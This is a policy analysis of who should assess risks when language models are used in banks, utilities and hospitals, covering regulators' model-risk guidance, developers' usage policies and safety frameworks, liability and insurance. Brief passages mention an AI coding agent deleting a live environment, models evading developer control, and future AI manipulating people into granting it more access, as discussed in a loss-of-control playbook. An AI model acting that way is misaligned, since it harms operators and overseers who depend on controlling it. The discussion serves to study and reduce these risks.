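Suppose a bank's monitoring software produces 50,000 alerts a year about possible money laundering. For each alert, an investigator reads the customer's records and either closes the alert or looks further. The bank reports 2,500 of the alerts, or 5 percent, to the government. A supplier now offers a tool, based on a developer's language model, that condenses each customer's records to half a page. These figures and those below are illustrative.

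The most dangerous error in a summary is an omission. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so nine deposits of $9,500 at different branches suggest that someone is avoiding the rule. If the summary mentions only "regular cash deposits", the investigator may close the alert. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion in American penalties because its weak controls had failed to prevent money laundering.

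SR 26-2 does not cover the tool, both because it is generative and because it produces text instead of a quantitative estimate. The bank can still try each of the classic steps.

| Step | What the bank can do | What it cannot do without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Check the instructions, the records supplied and the tool's response to small changes | Examine what the model learned from, or what the training data lacked |
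| Outcomes analysis | Compare summaries with the full records of past cases | Find out whether the developer's own tests exposed weaknesses on similar work |
| Ongoing monitoring | Recheck a sample every week and rerun old alerts | Keep a version after the developer retires it |
| Effective challenge | Restrict the tool or stop using it | Get the model itself changed |

**Conceptual soundness.** The bank can make sure the tool receives the whole account history and not just the last 90 days. It can require every statement in a summary to point to a transaction, which exposes invented facts but not missing ones. It can also add a suspicious deposit to an old record and see whether the summary mentions it. Without the training data, the bank cannot tell whether the model saw many trade invoices in Vietnamese, for example, so it has to test those separately. SR 26-2 suggests comparing a model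 with others when its theory is hard to evaluate, but language models tend to make the same mistakes.

**Outcomes analysis.** The choice of test cases strongly affects how much a test can show. A random sample of 600 past alerts would contain only about 30 that the bank reported. Even if the tool left nothing important out of those 30 summaries, its true omission rate for reported cases could be almost 10 percent, or up to about 240 faulty summaries a year among the cases that matter most. If the bank instead tested 300 reported cases and found no omissions, the upper limit would fall to about 1 percent, or about 25 summaries a year.

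The bank rarely learns whether a customer was laundering money, so it has to treat its investigators' past decisions as the right answers, even though the investigators missed some cases too. Once the tool is in use, its mistakes become harder to find because nobody normally reopens a closed alert. Reviewers therefore have to recheck a sample of closed alerts using the full records, before they see the summaries.

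The developer's test results could help the bank decide what to check. For example, they might show that the model tends to lose details in the middle of long documents. But if the supplier is an integrator that rents the model, it may not have these results either.

**Ongoing monitoring.** Suppose reviewers check 100 summaries a week and normally find an important omission in 2 percent of them. If a new version of the model doubles that rate, the reviewers would need about five weeks to have a good chance of noticing, during which the tool would summarise about 4,800 alerts. The bank could find the problem before switching by running the new version on a fixed set of old alerts, but only if the supplier announces the change. The bank can ask for a stable version and advance notice in the contract, though a small bank may not get them.

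**Effective challenge.** SR 11-7 suited a bank whose reviewers could send a model back to the colleagues who built it. With a language model the bank did not build, reviewers can change the instructions or require investigators to read the full records of high-risk customers. If those measures fail, reviewers can only recommend that the bank stop using the tool, and they need enough standing to win that argument against a department that has already cut its staff.

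The OCC's comparison could make this tool look safer than it is, because the tool drafts internal documents and does not start payments. But an investigator who reads only the tool's summary cannot see what the summary left out. A better guide here is the decision that depends on the output, which the OCC's framework also lets a bank consider.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept language models inside their guidance, or proposed to include them.

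| Guidance | Status | Main audience | Does it cover the alert tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | In effect since April 2026 | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | No |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models | Probably, because a model's output can be qualitative |
| Canada, E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Probably, because the definition includes AI methods |
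| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Yes, as proposed |

Under Britain's SS1/23, a bank should satisfy itself that a supplier has validated its model to the bank's standards. The bank should also validate its own use of the model and monitor the results. It can do this for the alert tool, but checking the supplier's validation is very difficult if the developer does not disclose its data and tests.

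Canada's revised E-23 has banks rate each model's risk and match their checks to the rating, including for models from outside suppliers. Singapore's proposal, the most specific to AI, would have institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. A bank's reliance on the alert tool would grow, for instance, if investigators stopped opening the full records.

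These three approaches put the duty on the bank, as the American one does. None of them gives the bank a right to a developer's training data, so a British or Canadian bank would face the same limits with the alert tool. Its supervisor could at least ask why it used the tool despite those limits. The lists of critical technology suppliers in the UK and EU do not solve this problem because they do not include the specialist AI developers.

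### Could utilities and hospitals do the same?

Whether or not the law should require it, a utility or hospital could copy much of this at modest cost and without access to the developer's secrets. It could list the models it uses and what each is for. It could test each model on the organization's own past cases before relying on it, and again whenever the model or the job changes. It could also give someone outside the project the power to stop it.

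Full validation needs specialists. If validating one tool took two people three months, a hospital with five tools that each change twice a year would need five full-time validators. A large bank already employs such people, but a rural hospital or a small water company may have none. American supervisors do not expect the full approach even from most smaller banks, and the OCC clarified in 2025 that community banks need not validate their models every year.

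Banks also have supervisors who visit regularly and can read confidential records. American nuclear plants similarly have federal inspectors permanently on site. Most hospitals and water companies have no inspector who would ask how they tested a language model. Without one, a manager under pressure to save money could let the checks lapse, and nobody outside would know.

Hospitals have an advantage over utilities because they see many patients and often learn what happened to them. Penda Health's clinics could compare thousands of visits with and without an AI tool. A grid operator has few emergencies to learn from and would have to rely more on simulators.

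Both would also need a broader definition of harm. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences", which suits a bank whose main concern is losing money. A utility that used the same definition could leave out the harm a blackout does to its customers.

Operators could share the work. The proposed American guidance on suppliers would let banks use a consortium to help manage third-party risk, and fifty hospitals could likewise pay one team to test a model they all use. Each hospital would still have to test the model with its own instructions, records and staff, and a weakness the shared team missed would remain at all fifty. But the hospitals could negotiate together, which would give them a better chance of getting the developer to share its test results and warn them before changing the model.

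## What do AI developers restrict and assess themselves?

Developers restrict how customers may use their models, but they often cannot tell whether customers comply. When developers assess a model, they mostly examine what it can do. A few of their rules also refer to where or how widely people use it, but these concern catastrophes more than ordinary mistakes.

### What the usage policies allow

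A usage policy lists the uses that a developer forbids or allows only on certain conditions. The large developers all forbid attacks on infrastructure in some form. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, has a section on critical infrastructure that covers power grids, water treatment and medical devices. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to destroy or break into other people's systems. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that helps someone disrupt others' infrastructure or services. None of these bans stops a utility from using a model on its own equipment.

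The developers differ much more on that kind of use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for cases in which its model, Claude, takes physical actions autonomously. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, for example by switching high-voltage circuits or running an industrial process. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment or a controller that works independently of the model must enforce any limits on temperature, pressure or voltage, as engineers also recommend for industrial control.

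However, Anthropic exempts commands that a qualified person reviews first, and systems that monitor equipment without controlling it. An assistant that recommends switching steps to a grid engineer therefore has no special conditions to meet, and neither does an AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm program. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review some kinds of advice, but only advice about an individual, such as a patient or a borrower.

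OpenAI bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists critical infrastructure and product safety components among those areas. A year earlier, its *Usage policies* referred to "high-stakes decisions". The word "actions" also covers transactions and other steps, so the ban now applies more clearly to AI agents. OpenAI does not specify how qualified the reviewer must be.

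Google's AI policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as health care and finance, and does not mention running infrastructure. Google's cloud contract (Google, 2026) is much stricter. The October 2025 version bans any activity in which the use or failure of its services "would reasonably be expected to lead to" death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Its examples include nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support. This is the only one of these rules based mainly on the consequences of a failure. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a tracker with machine-written summaries, reports that Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026.

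Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, as it stood in July 2025, required appropriate human oversight of decisions and actions that could have serious consequences for someone's legal or financial position. Meta had the broadest ban. Its policy for Llama 4, a set of open-weight models released in April 2025, prohibits uses related to the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery".

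The table applies four of these policies to the grid-switching example, on a plain reading of their terms.

| Policy | Model recommends steps to an engineer | Model opens and closes breakers by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allowed without special conditions | Allowed if someone can stop it and separate equipment enforces the limits |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Allowed, because the engineer reviews each step | Banned, unless OpenAI grants an exception |
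| Google Cloud, October 2025 | Unclear | Probably banned |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Probably banned | Banned |

Anthropic's approach suits equipment that has to act faster than a person can approve each step. It also does not depend on reviewers to catch errors, which they often miss. But OpenAI's rule covers more kinds of infrastructure. An agent that manages part of a payment system does not control machinery and may not advise individuals, so Anthropic sets no special conditions for it. OpenAI would require human review if the agent's actions could affect people's access to essential services.

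### Business customers

None of these policies has a general exemption for businesses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes a partial exemption in the previous version of its policy, which applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers would see, and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy drops that limit, though it still exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific person. Microsoft's code applies to both customers and the applications they build.

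OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to its policy for a particular use after reviewing the safeguards, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain governments. OpenAI's review is one of the few times a developer examines a single deployment before it begins, but it happens only if the customer wants to do something the policy forbids.

Anthropic also tells customers who connect its models to hardware that they "should assess and understand" what could happen if something went wrong, how many people it could affect, and how much control they would keep. This is close to a consequence assessment of a particular deployment, but it does not cover how likely an error is. Government auditors found the same gap in American agencies' reports on AI. Anthropic does not require customers to write the assessment down or share it with the company.

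### How developers enforce their policies

Developers enforce these policies mainly by looking for signs of misuse. Anthropic monitors how people use its models and may warn, limit or cut off a customer. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Under its cloud contract, Google may also log a customer's prompts if its tools detect possible abuse.

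These methods can catch someone who asks for malicious software, but they are much less useful for checking the conditions on physical equipment. A request to change a pump's speed does not show whether a qualified person is watching the pump or whether a separate controller limits the pressure.

The developer knows even less about an operator that gets access to the model through another company. Requests from many operators may reach the developer through a single integrator's account. Suppose an integrator sends a million requests a month, of which 2,000 come from a water company. A developer that read 500 of the million at random would expect to see one from the water company, and might not recognise it. When an operator buys access through a cloud company, the cloud company holds the customer's account and may run the model on its own servers. Anthropic's policy covers customers of cloud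 companies and resellers, and people who use products built on its models, but Anthropic does not necessarily know who they are.

Meta's ban on using Llama 4 to run infrastructure is the broadest of these rules. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the model's weights are open and Meta doesn't see users' requests.

In early 2022, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they could go live, which was a better way to find out what customers were building than the methods it has used since. That October it stopped making customers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register, relying on monitoring instead. Since November 2026, companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval, but an integrator that only builds a model into its product does not. OpenAI will therefore learn more from the new rule about resellers than about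 the use of its models in control rooms.

Reviewing every application would be a huge task for developers because so many companies now build on these models. It would take much less work to ask customers, on a short registration form, only whether their product would control equipment or support an essential service. The answers would help developers decide which customers to ask for more information.

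Cutting off a customer can also do harm. Under its cloud contract, Google can immediately suspend a customer for a banned high-risk use. If a control room depended on the model, the suspension would have the same effect as a supplier outage. Anthropic requires equipment to hold a safe state when the connection fails, which would reduce this danger, but only for the physical equipment the requirement covers.

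The contract also leaves most of the cost of an error with the customer. Google generally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid for the services in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost revenue and indirect losses. A utility that had paid $200,000 in that period could recover at most $200,000 from Google after a $5 million outage. If the utility had broken the ban on high-risk activities, it would also have to defend Google against lawsuits from others who suffered losses.

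### What triggers a developer's own assessment

Safety frameworks, which grew out of the idea of if-then commitments, set out when developers will assess a model for catastrophic risks. The most common trigger is a new or more capable model.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) describes "capability and usage thresholds" for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last threshold depends partly on where people use a model, so it comes closest to weighing errors by their consequences. But a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, so the threshold does not cover a model that simply misreads a pressure gauge.

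Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws. That framework's tiers are based on model capabilities, so the threshold that refers to usage is in Anthropic's voluntary framework.

Developers can also assess risk at regular intervals. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. These reports could cover a change in how customers use a model even if the model itself has not changed, provided the company knew about it.

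In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the triggers for a new assessment included significant changes in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, if they made earlier assessments out of date. OpenAI makes these changes itself, so a utility that moved a model from the office to the control room would not trigger a new assessment. Google DeepMind organises its framework around "critical capability levels", and Stix and colleagues cite its commitment to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". None of these triggers depends on reaching a particular number of users.

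### Why developers focus on capability

The main practical reason developers assess a model's abilities rather than its deployments is timing. They can test abilities and add safeguards before release, but they cannot test deployments that do not exist yet. For the dangers that most worry developers, such as help with biological weapons, acting after release may be too late.

OpenAI's 2025 framework set more specific criteria for which risks to track. The harm had to be plausible, severe, measurable with capability tests, newly possible because of AI, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2003 blackout cost far less than that. A similar blackout caused by a model's error would also not be a new kind of harm, because conventional software has already contributed to such a blackout.

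Developers also regard deployment as the customer's responsibility. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do, and OpenAI warns that its policies do not replace legal requirements or professional duties. This is reasonable for a single plant, because its engineers know which valves are dangerous and the developer does not. It is a weaker reason for the developer to ignore use altogether, because the developer may be the only company able to notice if a hundred utilities ask the same model similar questions.

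### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it must always assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from loss of control, from cyberattack and from harmful manipulation, but not those from ordinary error.

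Elsewhere, the Code gives more weight to deployment. When developers look for other systemic risks, they must consider factors such as a model's access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and the number of businesses and people using it. They must also update their report on a model if they have reason to think its risks may no longer be acceptable. A material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems can be such a reason. This is the clearest trigger based on use in any of these documents, but it depends on the developer noticing the change and on the resulting risk being large enough to count as systemic.

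SB 53 is narrower than its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage suggests. To be a catastrophic risk under the law, the harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
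- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If an engineer followed a model's wrong advice and the resulting blackout killed 60 people, none of the three would apply. An agent that accidentally opened the wrong breakers would probably fall outside the definition too, since murder and assault generally require more than an honest error. The law therefore does not cover ordinary error. It does require developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so a utility could at least learn that the developer never meant the model for control rooms.

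### The Loss of Control Playbook

In the Loss of Control Playbook, published in November 2025 by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Stix and colleagues take the opposite view to the developers'. They think that the role of a model's abilities and tendencies in causing loss of control is still poorly understood, and that it is better to act now on the model's surroundings. Anthropic's capability levels turned out to be ambiguous, which gives this view some support.

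They expect economic and strategic pressure to push more capable AI into critical sectors, where a failure could have much larger effects. Their argument is about severity, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. They propose acting on three things:

| Factor | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The use and the environment | Decide whether the stakes are high; check whether a failure could spread to other systems |
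| Affordances | The means the AI has of affecting the world | Remove those it does not need; work out what the others could enable |
| Permissions | What the AI may do with those means | Allow only what the task requires |

For example, a water company's assistant might read pressure data over a network that also connects to the pumps. The connection is an affordance, and authority to change the pumps' speed is a permission. If the company only withholds the permission, a mistake in the access settings could grant it. Amazon blamed such a mistake when its coding agent deleted a live environment. If the assistant needs only the readings, a one-way link removes the affordance as well.

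Stix and colleagues are concerned with loss of control, which at its worst means human extinction. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain. Many ordinary errors do similar harm without any loss of control. The proposed limits would still help with these errors, because an AI that cannot reach a pump cannot damage it, whether by mistake or in pursuit of hidden aims. The researchers also expect that malfunctions might occur even if misalignment were solved.

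Some of the developers' advice has little to do with ordinary error, such as preparing for future AI that manipulates people into giving it more access. The larger gap is that restricting an AI's permissions does not protect people who rely on its advice. Tighter permissions would not have stopped FirstEnergy's failed alarm program from misleading the operators, and they would not make an AI's alarm summary more reliable. Reviewing the deployment context could at least identify the danger.

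## Who should assess the risk of a particular deployment?

The operator should decide whether a deployment is safe enough, because it knows what the consequences of an error would be and can refuse to switch the model on. To decide well, it needs the developer and the integrator to tell it in writing what they have tested and assumed. Carmakers and their suppliers already divide safety work this way. Today's contracts and insurance policies do little to encourage this division of work for AI, and small operators would need help checking whether a deployment is safe enough.

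### A model that drafts switching orders

A switching order is a written list of steps for taking part of a power grid out of service. It names the breakers to open, their sequence, and the points where staff must connect the line to earth before a crew touches it. Suppose a utility wants a general-purpose model to draft these orders from a work request and a network diagram. An engineer will check each draft before staff carry it out. A wrong order could black out a neighbourhood or leave a line live while someone is working on it.

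An opinion column in the trade publication RTO Insider considers a similar case, in which AI advises a control-room operator during switching. It concludes that being right "nine out of 10 times" would be an unacceptable risk. That is clearly true if staff carry out the AI's drafts unchecked. If the drafts are checked first, no single party has all the information needed to judge the risk.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
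|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's typical mistakes; planned version changes | Training, testing, and how long each version stays available |
| Integrator | The instructions, data and tools the model receives | Limits on the drafts and how engineers see them |
| Utility | Who loses power if an order is wrong; what staff can do without the model | The review, the permissions, and whether to use the model at all |
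| Regulator | How many utilities use the same model, if it asks them | Minimum requirements for all of them |

### The least-cost avoider

Many lawyers and economists argue that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should have to pay for the resulting harm. That party, the "least-cost avoider", then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea around 1970.

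Suppose 50 utilities use the drafting tool, and a new version of the model starts leaving out earthing steps. The developer could test for this once for $400,000, or $8,000 per utility. If each utility ran its own tests for $60,000, they would spend $3 million in total, so the developer is the least-cost avoider. But if the error comes from a diagram that one utility forgot to update after rebuilding a substation, that utility can fix it for a few thousand dollars, while the developer would have to inspect 50 grids to find it. The least-cost avoider therefore depends on the cause of the error, which nobody knows in advance.

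Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. This is closer to the question of who should assess a deployment. Their test favours the utility, which can weigh a possible outage against the hours the model would save, but only if the utility can get the information it lacks.

Where the law places the duty to assess risk matters more when a utility cannot easily bargain with the developer, for example by paying it to run the tests. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that even large companies often accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are so few developers. A small utility has even less bargaining power.

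### Leaving it to the utility

Only the utility can find out which lines supply a hospital, plant errors in drafts to see how many its engineers miss, and keep enough people who can write an order by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sets out a five-step "consequence-driven" assessment for electric utilities and grid operators. It starts with the business gaps that AI could fill, so a utility with no real need for the tool can find that out early.

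Many utilities lack the staff to assess the risk of a deployment. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report on a 2024 workshop, lists differences in resources as its first finding. Larger companies struggle too. RAND cites a Deloitte survey of companies already adopting AI, in which only one in five had a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents". A drafting tool needs less governance than an autonomous agent, but a rural electricity cooperative probably has fewer specialists than most of the companies in that survey.

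A utility may also mistake its familiarity with a model for evidence that the model is safe. According to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, utility leaders at a 2026 industry conference stressed that field staff gain confidence more from repeatable results than from perfect accuracy. But repeatable results can still be dangerous, since a model could leave out the same earthing step every time.

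Finally, a utility that assesses itself has some reason to be lenient, because its customers bear much of the cost of an outage.

### Leaving it to the developer

The developer can test a model once for all its users, and only the developer can retrain it or delay the release of a faulty version. The usual objection to having developers assess the risk is that they cannot foresee every use. The same model may draft switching orders, legal letters and school timetables, and no developer has experts in every industry.

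A developer that doesn't know a utility's grid can't judge the consequences of its model's errors there, but it can still measure how often some of them occur. It can test whether the model copies equipment labels exactly, keeps steps in sequence and notices that a diagram is missing. Many infrastructure jobs depend on these abilities. The developer could publish the error rates and leave others to work out the consequences.

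If the developer alone had to assess every deployment, it might ban infrastructure uses, as Meta did for Llama 4. That would protect the developer, but utilities would lose a tool that might make fewer mistakes than tired engineers.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts (79 percent) completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

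The experts rated responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). For nearly all the risks, the median for general-purpose AI developers was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Developers' vulnerability was usually 3 or 4. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 percent of the answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. Developers' high responsibility ratings met that test for most risks.

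This is good evidence that AI risk specialists do not want to leave safety to users, but much weaker evidence about who should assess a tool for drafting switching orders. The experts rated broad categories, such as cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, over five years. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe of these, action by deployers or users would come too late. But an engineer can reject a bad switching order before anyone carries it out.

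The study's categories also fit utilities badly. Its "infrastructure providers" supply computing power and data, not electricity. A utility that uses AI in its own work would be a "deployer", and the experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts also rated how vulnerable each sector was, but the study grouped utilities with shops, warehouses and transport companies.

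The questionnaire used a single rating for who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. For a switching order, these may be three different companies. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. Only nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, and some of the experts had nominated themselves, so the panel may have been more worried about AI than other specialists are.

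### Leaving it to the integrator or a regulator

EU law gives most of the work to the integrator, which decides what the product is for. The integrator can also build in checks that the utility would struggle to add, such as a program that rejects any order naming a breaker that does not exist. But the integrator has to design for a typical customer, and may not know that a particular utility has only one power line into a town. If the utility builds the tool itself, there is no separate integrator.

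A regulator can find out that 40 utilities use the same model to draft their orders. *From Code to Concrete* (Kolasky) calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on before a failure exposes their weaknesses. A register of the models that utilities use would extend that mapping to control rooms.

A regulator could not assess every deployment, however. The United States has nearly 3,000 electric utilities. If each had five uses of AI, and one specialist needed two weeks to assess each use, assessing them all once would take about 600 person-years. The regulator would do better to set a standard test, inspect a sample of assessments, and look closely at any model that many utilities depend on.

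### A precedent from the car industry

The remaining option is to split the duty. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that technology and policy experts have urged developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more closely. But cooperation does not determine who has to do what. The car industry divides the duty more precisely.

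ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems in cars. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, it caused trouble for parts makers because they often did not know how a carmaker would use a part or what it would connect to. A chip, for example, might end up in a brake controller or a window motor. ISO (2012) devotes a chapter of its guidance to the solution, the "safety element out of context".

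A safety element out of context is a piece of hardware or software that a supplier develops without a full definition of the system around it. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier replaces the missing information with assumptions that it has to justify. These include the required safety grade, the timing, and how much fault-checking the rest of the system will do. The supplier designs and tests the part using those assumptions, then hands over the part and the assumptions together. Microchip, a chipmaker, requires in its *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the company building the chip into a system verify and fulfil every assumption.

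For example, a supplier might assume that a car can tolerate a faulty signal from its chip for 50 milliseconds, and design the chip to report faults within that time. A carmaker whose brakes can tolerate only 30 milliseconds would find the mismatch when it checked the assumption. It could then add another safeguard, ask the supplier to change the chip, or buy a different one. The supplier can therefore design and test the chip without knowing about those brakes, and the carmaker doesn't have to repeat the tests.

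According to Electronic Specifier, many component makers were highly critical of the arrangement at first, and it still requires a lot of documentation. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes how hard it is to apply across a supply chain that runs from chipmaker to parts supplier to carmaker. AI has a similar chain, and an integrator would have to pass on to the utility any of the developer's assumptions that only the utility can check.

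Language models are also harder to describe than chips, because developers replace them often and their mistakes vary with the wording of a request. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, has a section on deactivated code in chips. But an integrator cannot deactivate a language model's ability to write poetry or guess at a missing label, and can only limit what the model receives and what happens to its output.

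### What a statement for a language model could contain

In the switching case, the developer would write the entries about the model, and the integrator would add those about the product. The details below are illustrative.

| Subject | What the suppliers state or assume | What the utility verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The test results apply to one dated version, and the developer gives 90 days' notice before retiring it | The product uses that version |
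| Task | Staff use the tool for planned maintenance, not for restoring power after a storm | Staff cannot open it during an emergency |
| Data | The network diagram is less than 24 hours old | Updates arrive on time, including after construction work |
| Errors | 1 percent of 3,000 test orders had a dangerous mistake, usually a missing earthing step | The rate is similar on the utility's own past orders |
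| Human check | Engineers miss no more than one faulty order in 50 | Engineers catch errors that the utility plants in drafts |
| Separate protection | A simulator that does not use the model rejects orders that would overload a line | The simulator matches the real grid, and staff cannot skip it |
| Permissions | The model cannot operate breakers | Testers find no connection that would let it |
| Fallback | Staff can write an order by hand within an hour | Staff do so in regular exercises |

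The entry on human checking is a condition that the deployment has to meet, and engineers may fail to meet it. In the earlier grid-switching example, engineers who missed one error in 50 let one through about every five years. If a trial shows that they miss one in ten, an error gets through about every year. The utility must then improve the check, add another safeguard or keep writing orders by hand.

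Some entries would be hard to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that engineers miss fewer than one faulty order in 50, the utility would have to plant about 150 faulty orders, and the engineers would have to catch every one. At two a week, that would take almost a year and a half, so a small utility could not finish before launch. It could instead test whether engineers miss fewer than one in ten, which takes about 30 planted orders, and rely more on the simulator.

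The statement also helps answer the objection that developers cannot foresee every use. A developer that has never considered switching orders can still state that it tested its model only on English documents under 50 pages. The integrator then knows it has to test the model on longer ones.

### When a shared duty becomes nobody's

Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can produce an "accountability sink", in which many parties hold a duty and none acts on it. The American framework of 2024 had this weakness, because developers and operators were both asked to evaluate risks but no one had to combine the results. Saeri and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with developers and governments, and treat everyone else as an extra layer of defence.

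That may work for a model's dangerous capabilities, but for a single deployment it puts the main responsibility on parties that have never seen the grid. It would be better if every entry in the statement had one author and one verifier, and a named manager at the utility signed the whole assessment. The utility could not switch the model on until every entry was verified. If the developer had misreported the model's error rate, the developer, not the utility, would be responsible for that entry. Bank supervisors similarly expect a bank to answer for a model it bought, though they have trouble getting suppliers to provide the evidence.

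Signing off on a risk assessment is of little use if the person signing cannot judge its contents. Small utilities could share a testing team, as could hospitals, and the integrator could check the data and connections when it installs the product. A utility that cannot even test its own engineers should keep writing its switching orders by hand, which is slower but already works.

It also matters when the utility asks for the statement. Pendleton and colleagues urge every branch of the federal and state governments, as well as businesses and non-governmental bodies, to act on their recommendations soon. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They expect it to become prohibitively expensive to reverse course once AI is part of critical infrastructure.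 On a smaller scale, the utility can refuse to buy the drafting tool without a statement, but two years later, when the engineers who wrote orders by hand have left, it may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

### Liability and insurance

Liability could give each party a reason to do its share by making it pay for the results of its neglect. Contracts now largely prevent this. OpenAI's standard business terms, like Google's cloud contract, limit the company's liability to a year's fees, and Allen reports comparable terms from Anthropic and other developers. Developers protect customers against some copyright and patent claims, but not against injury claims.

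The utility may not pay the full cost either, because many American states let utilities limit what they owe customers for an outage. The developer's contract generally would not stop an injured line worker from suing the developer or the integrator, but the worker would have to prove that the product was defective or the company had been careless.

Insurers could require an assessment even where the law does not. Allen points out that American building owners follow fire safety codes largely because they cannot get fire insurance otherwise. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI tool until the utility has verified its suppliers' assumptions.

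Most insurers that have acted so far have tried to avoid the risk instead. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and Allen found that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests to remove AI coverage from existing policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The definition of generative AI in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained model that can create text, which would include the drafting tool.

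The clause is optional, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A utility whose policy lacks the clause may still have cover for injuries and damage. Specialist insurers also sell AI policies, but with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million. Such a policy would pay for the $5 million outage in the earlier example, but for at most a tenth of a $500 million regional blackout.

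Insurers have good reasons for caution. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright. It failed the criterion on the largest possible loss because a single faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and it failed another because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. A survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that many insurers cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. A verified statement of assumptions would give insurers much of the missing information about a single utility, but it would not make the losses of 50 utilities independent.

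For those shared losses, Allen recommends a federal backstop like the one for terrorism, in which the government covers part of the most extreme losses. Developers and utilities may take less care, though, if taxpayers cover the worst outcomes. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The prices would be rough, but to set them, insurers would have to ask which utilities share a model.

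Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security because insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their requirements inconsistently. An insurer that wants a utility's business might accept a completed statement without asking whether anyone has tested the engineers who check the drafts.
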